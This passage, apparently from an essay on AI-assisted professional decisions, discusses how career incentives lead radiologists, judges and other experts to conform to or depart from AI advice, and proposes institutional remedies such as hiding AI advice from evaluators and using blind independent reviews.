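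For example, suppose general advice is right 50% of the time and specific advice 70%. Her employer thinks she is 50% likely to be competent. Specific advice raises that estimate to 64% if it proves right and lowers it to 17% if it proves wrong. If she keeps her job only when the estimate is at least 50%, she has a 30% chance of losing it by giving specific advice. She will give it only if she values the job less than two-thirds as much as one correct decision, which is unlikely. If the employer lowers the threshold to 15%, she keeps her job either way and gives the specific advice.

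The mid-Atlantic bail judges offer some indirect evidence, since those facing re-election were more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Longer terms would mean fewer of these pre-election periods, but the judges may have wanted to look tough rather than protect themselves from blame.

Job security has drawbacks. The employer in Davies' example would keep incompetent experts too, and secure experts may work less hard. Security also doesn't remove every reason to show off. Lamont's self-employed economists had no boss to fear, yet they strayed further from the consensus.

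### Matching the rule to the setting

When the same kind of decision comes up often and the right answer is soon known, as with estimates of how long operations will take, employers can judge people mainly on their accuracy. They should hide the AI's advice from whoever sets pay or promotion. Job guarantees and legal protection add little here, because a good record already protects people who make an occasional mistake.

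A jury or newspaper may judge a professional on a single case, such as a missed brain bleed or a violent crime by a released defendant. A good average record won't protect her then, and the AI's advice is likely to become public. An opinion formed without seeing that advice and a review completed before anyone knows the outcome would show that her decision was reasonable. To limit the extra reading, a hospital could require the independent opinion only for certain patients, such as those with signs of a stroke. It must not choose them by the AI's flags, because the radiologist would then know the AI's answer before she looks at the scan.

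Decisions are hardest to judge when nobody can observe the alternative, as when a judge jails a defendant who might have caused no trouble. Conformity is most tempting in these cases because no outcome can reveal it. A court could ask other judges to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's recommendation or the original ruling. If the court assigns cases to judges at random, researchers can also compare strict and lenient judges, as Angelova and colleagues did, to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. This could show whether a judge's overrides help on average, but not whether a particular defendant should have been released.
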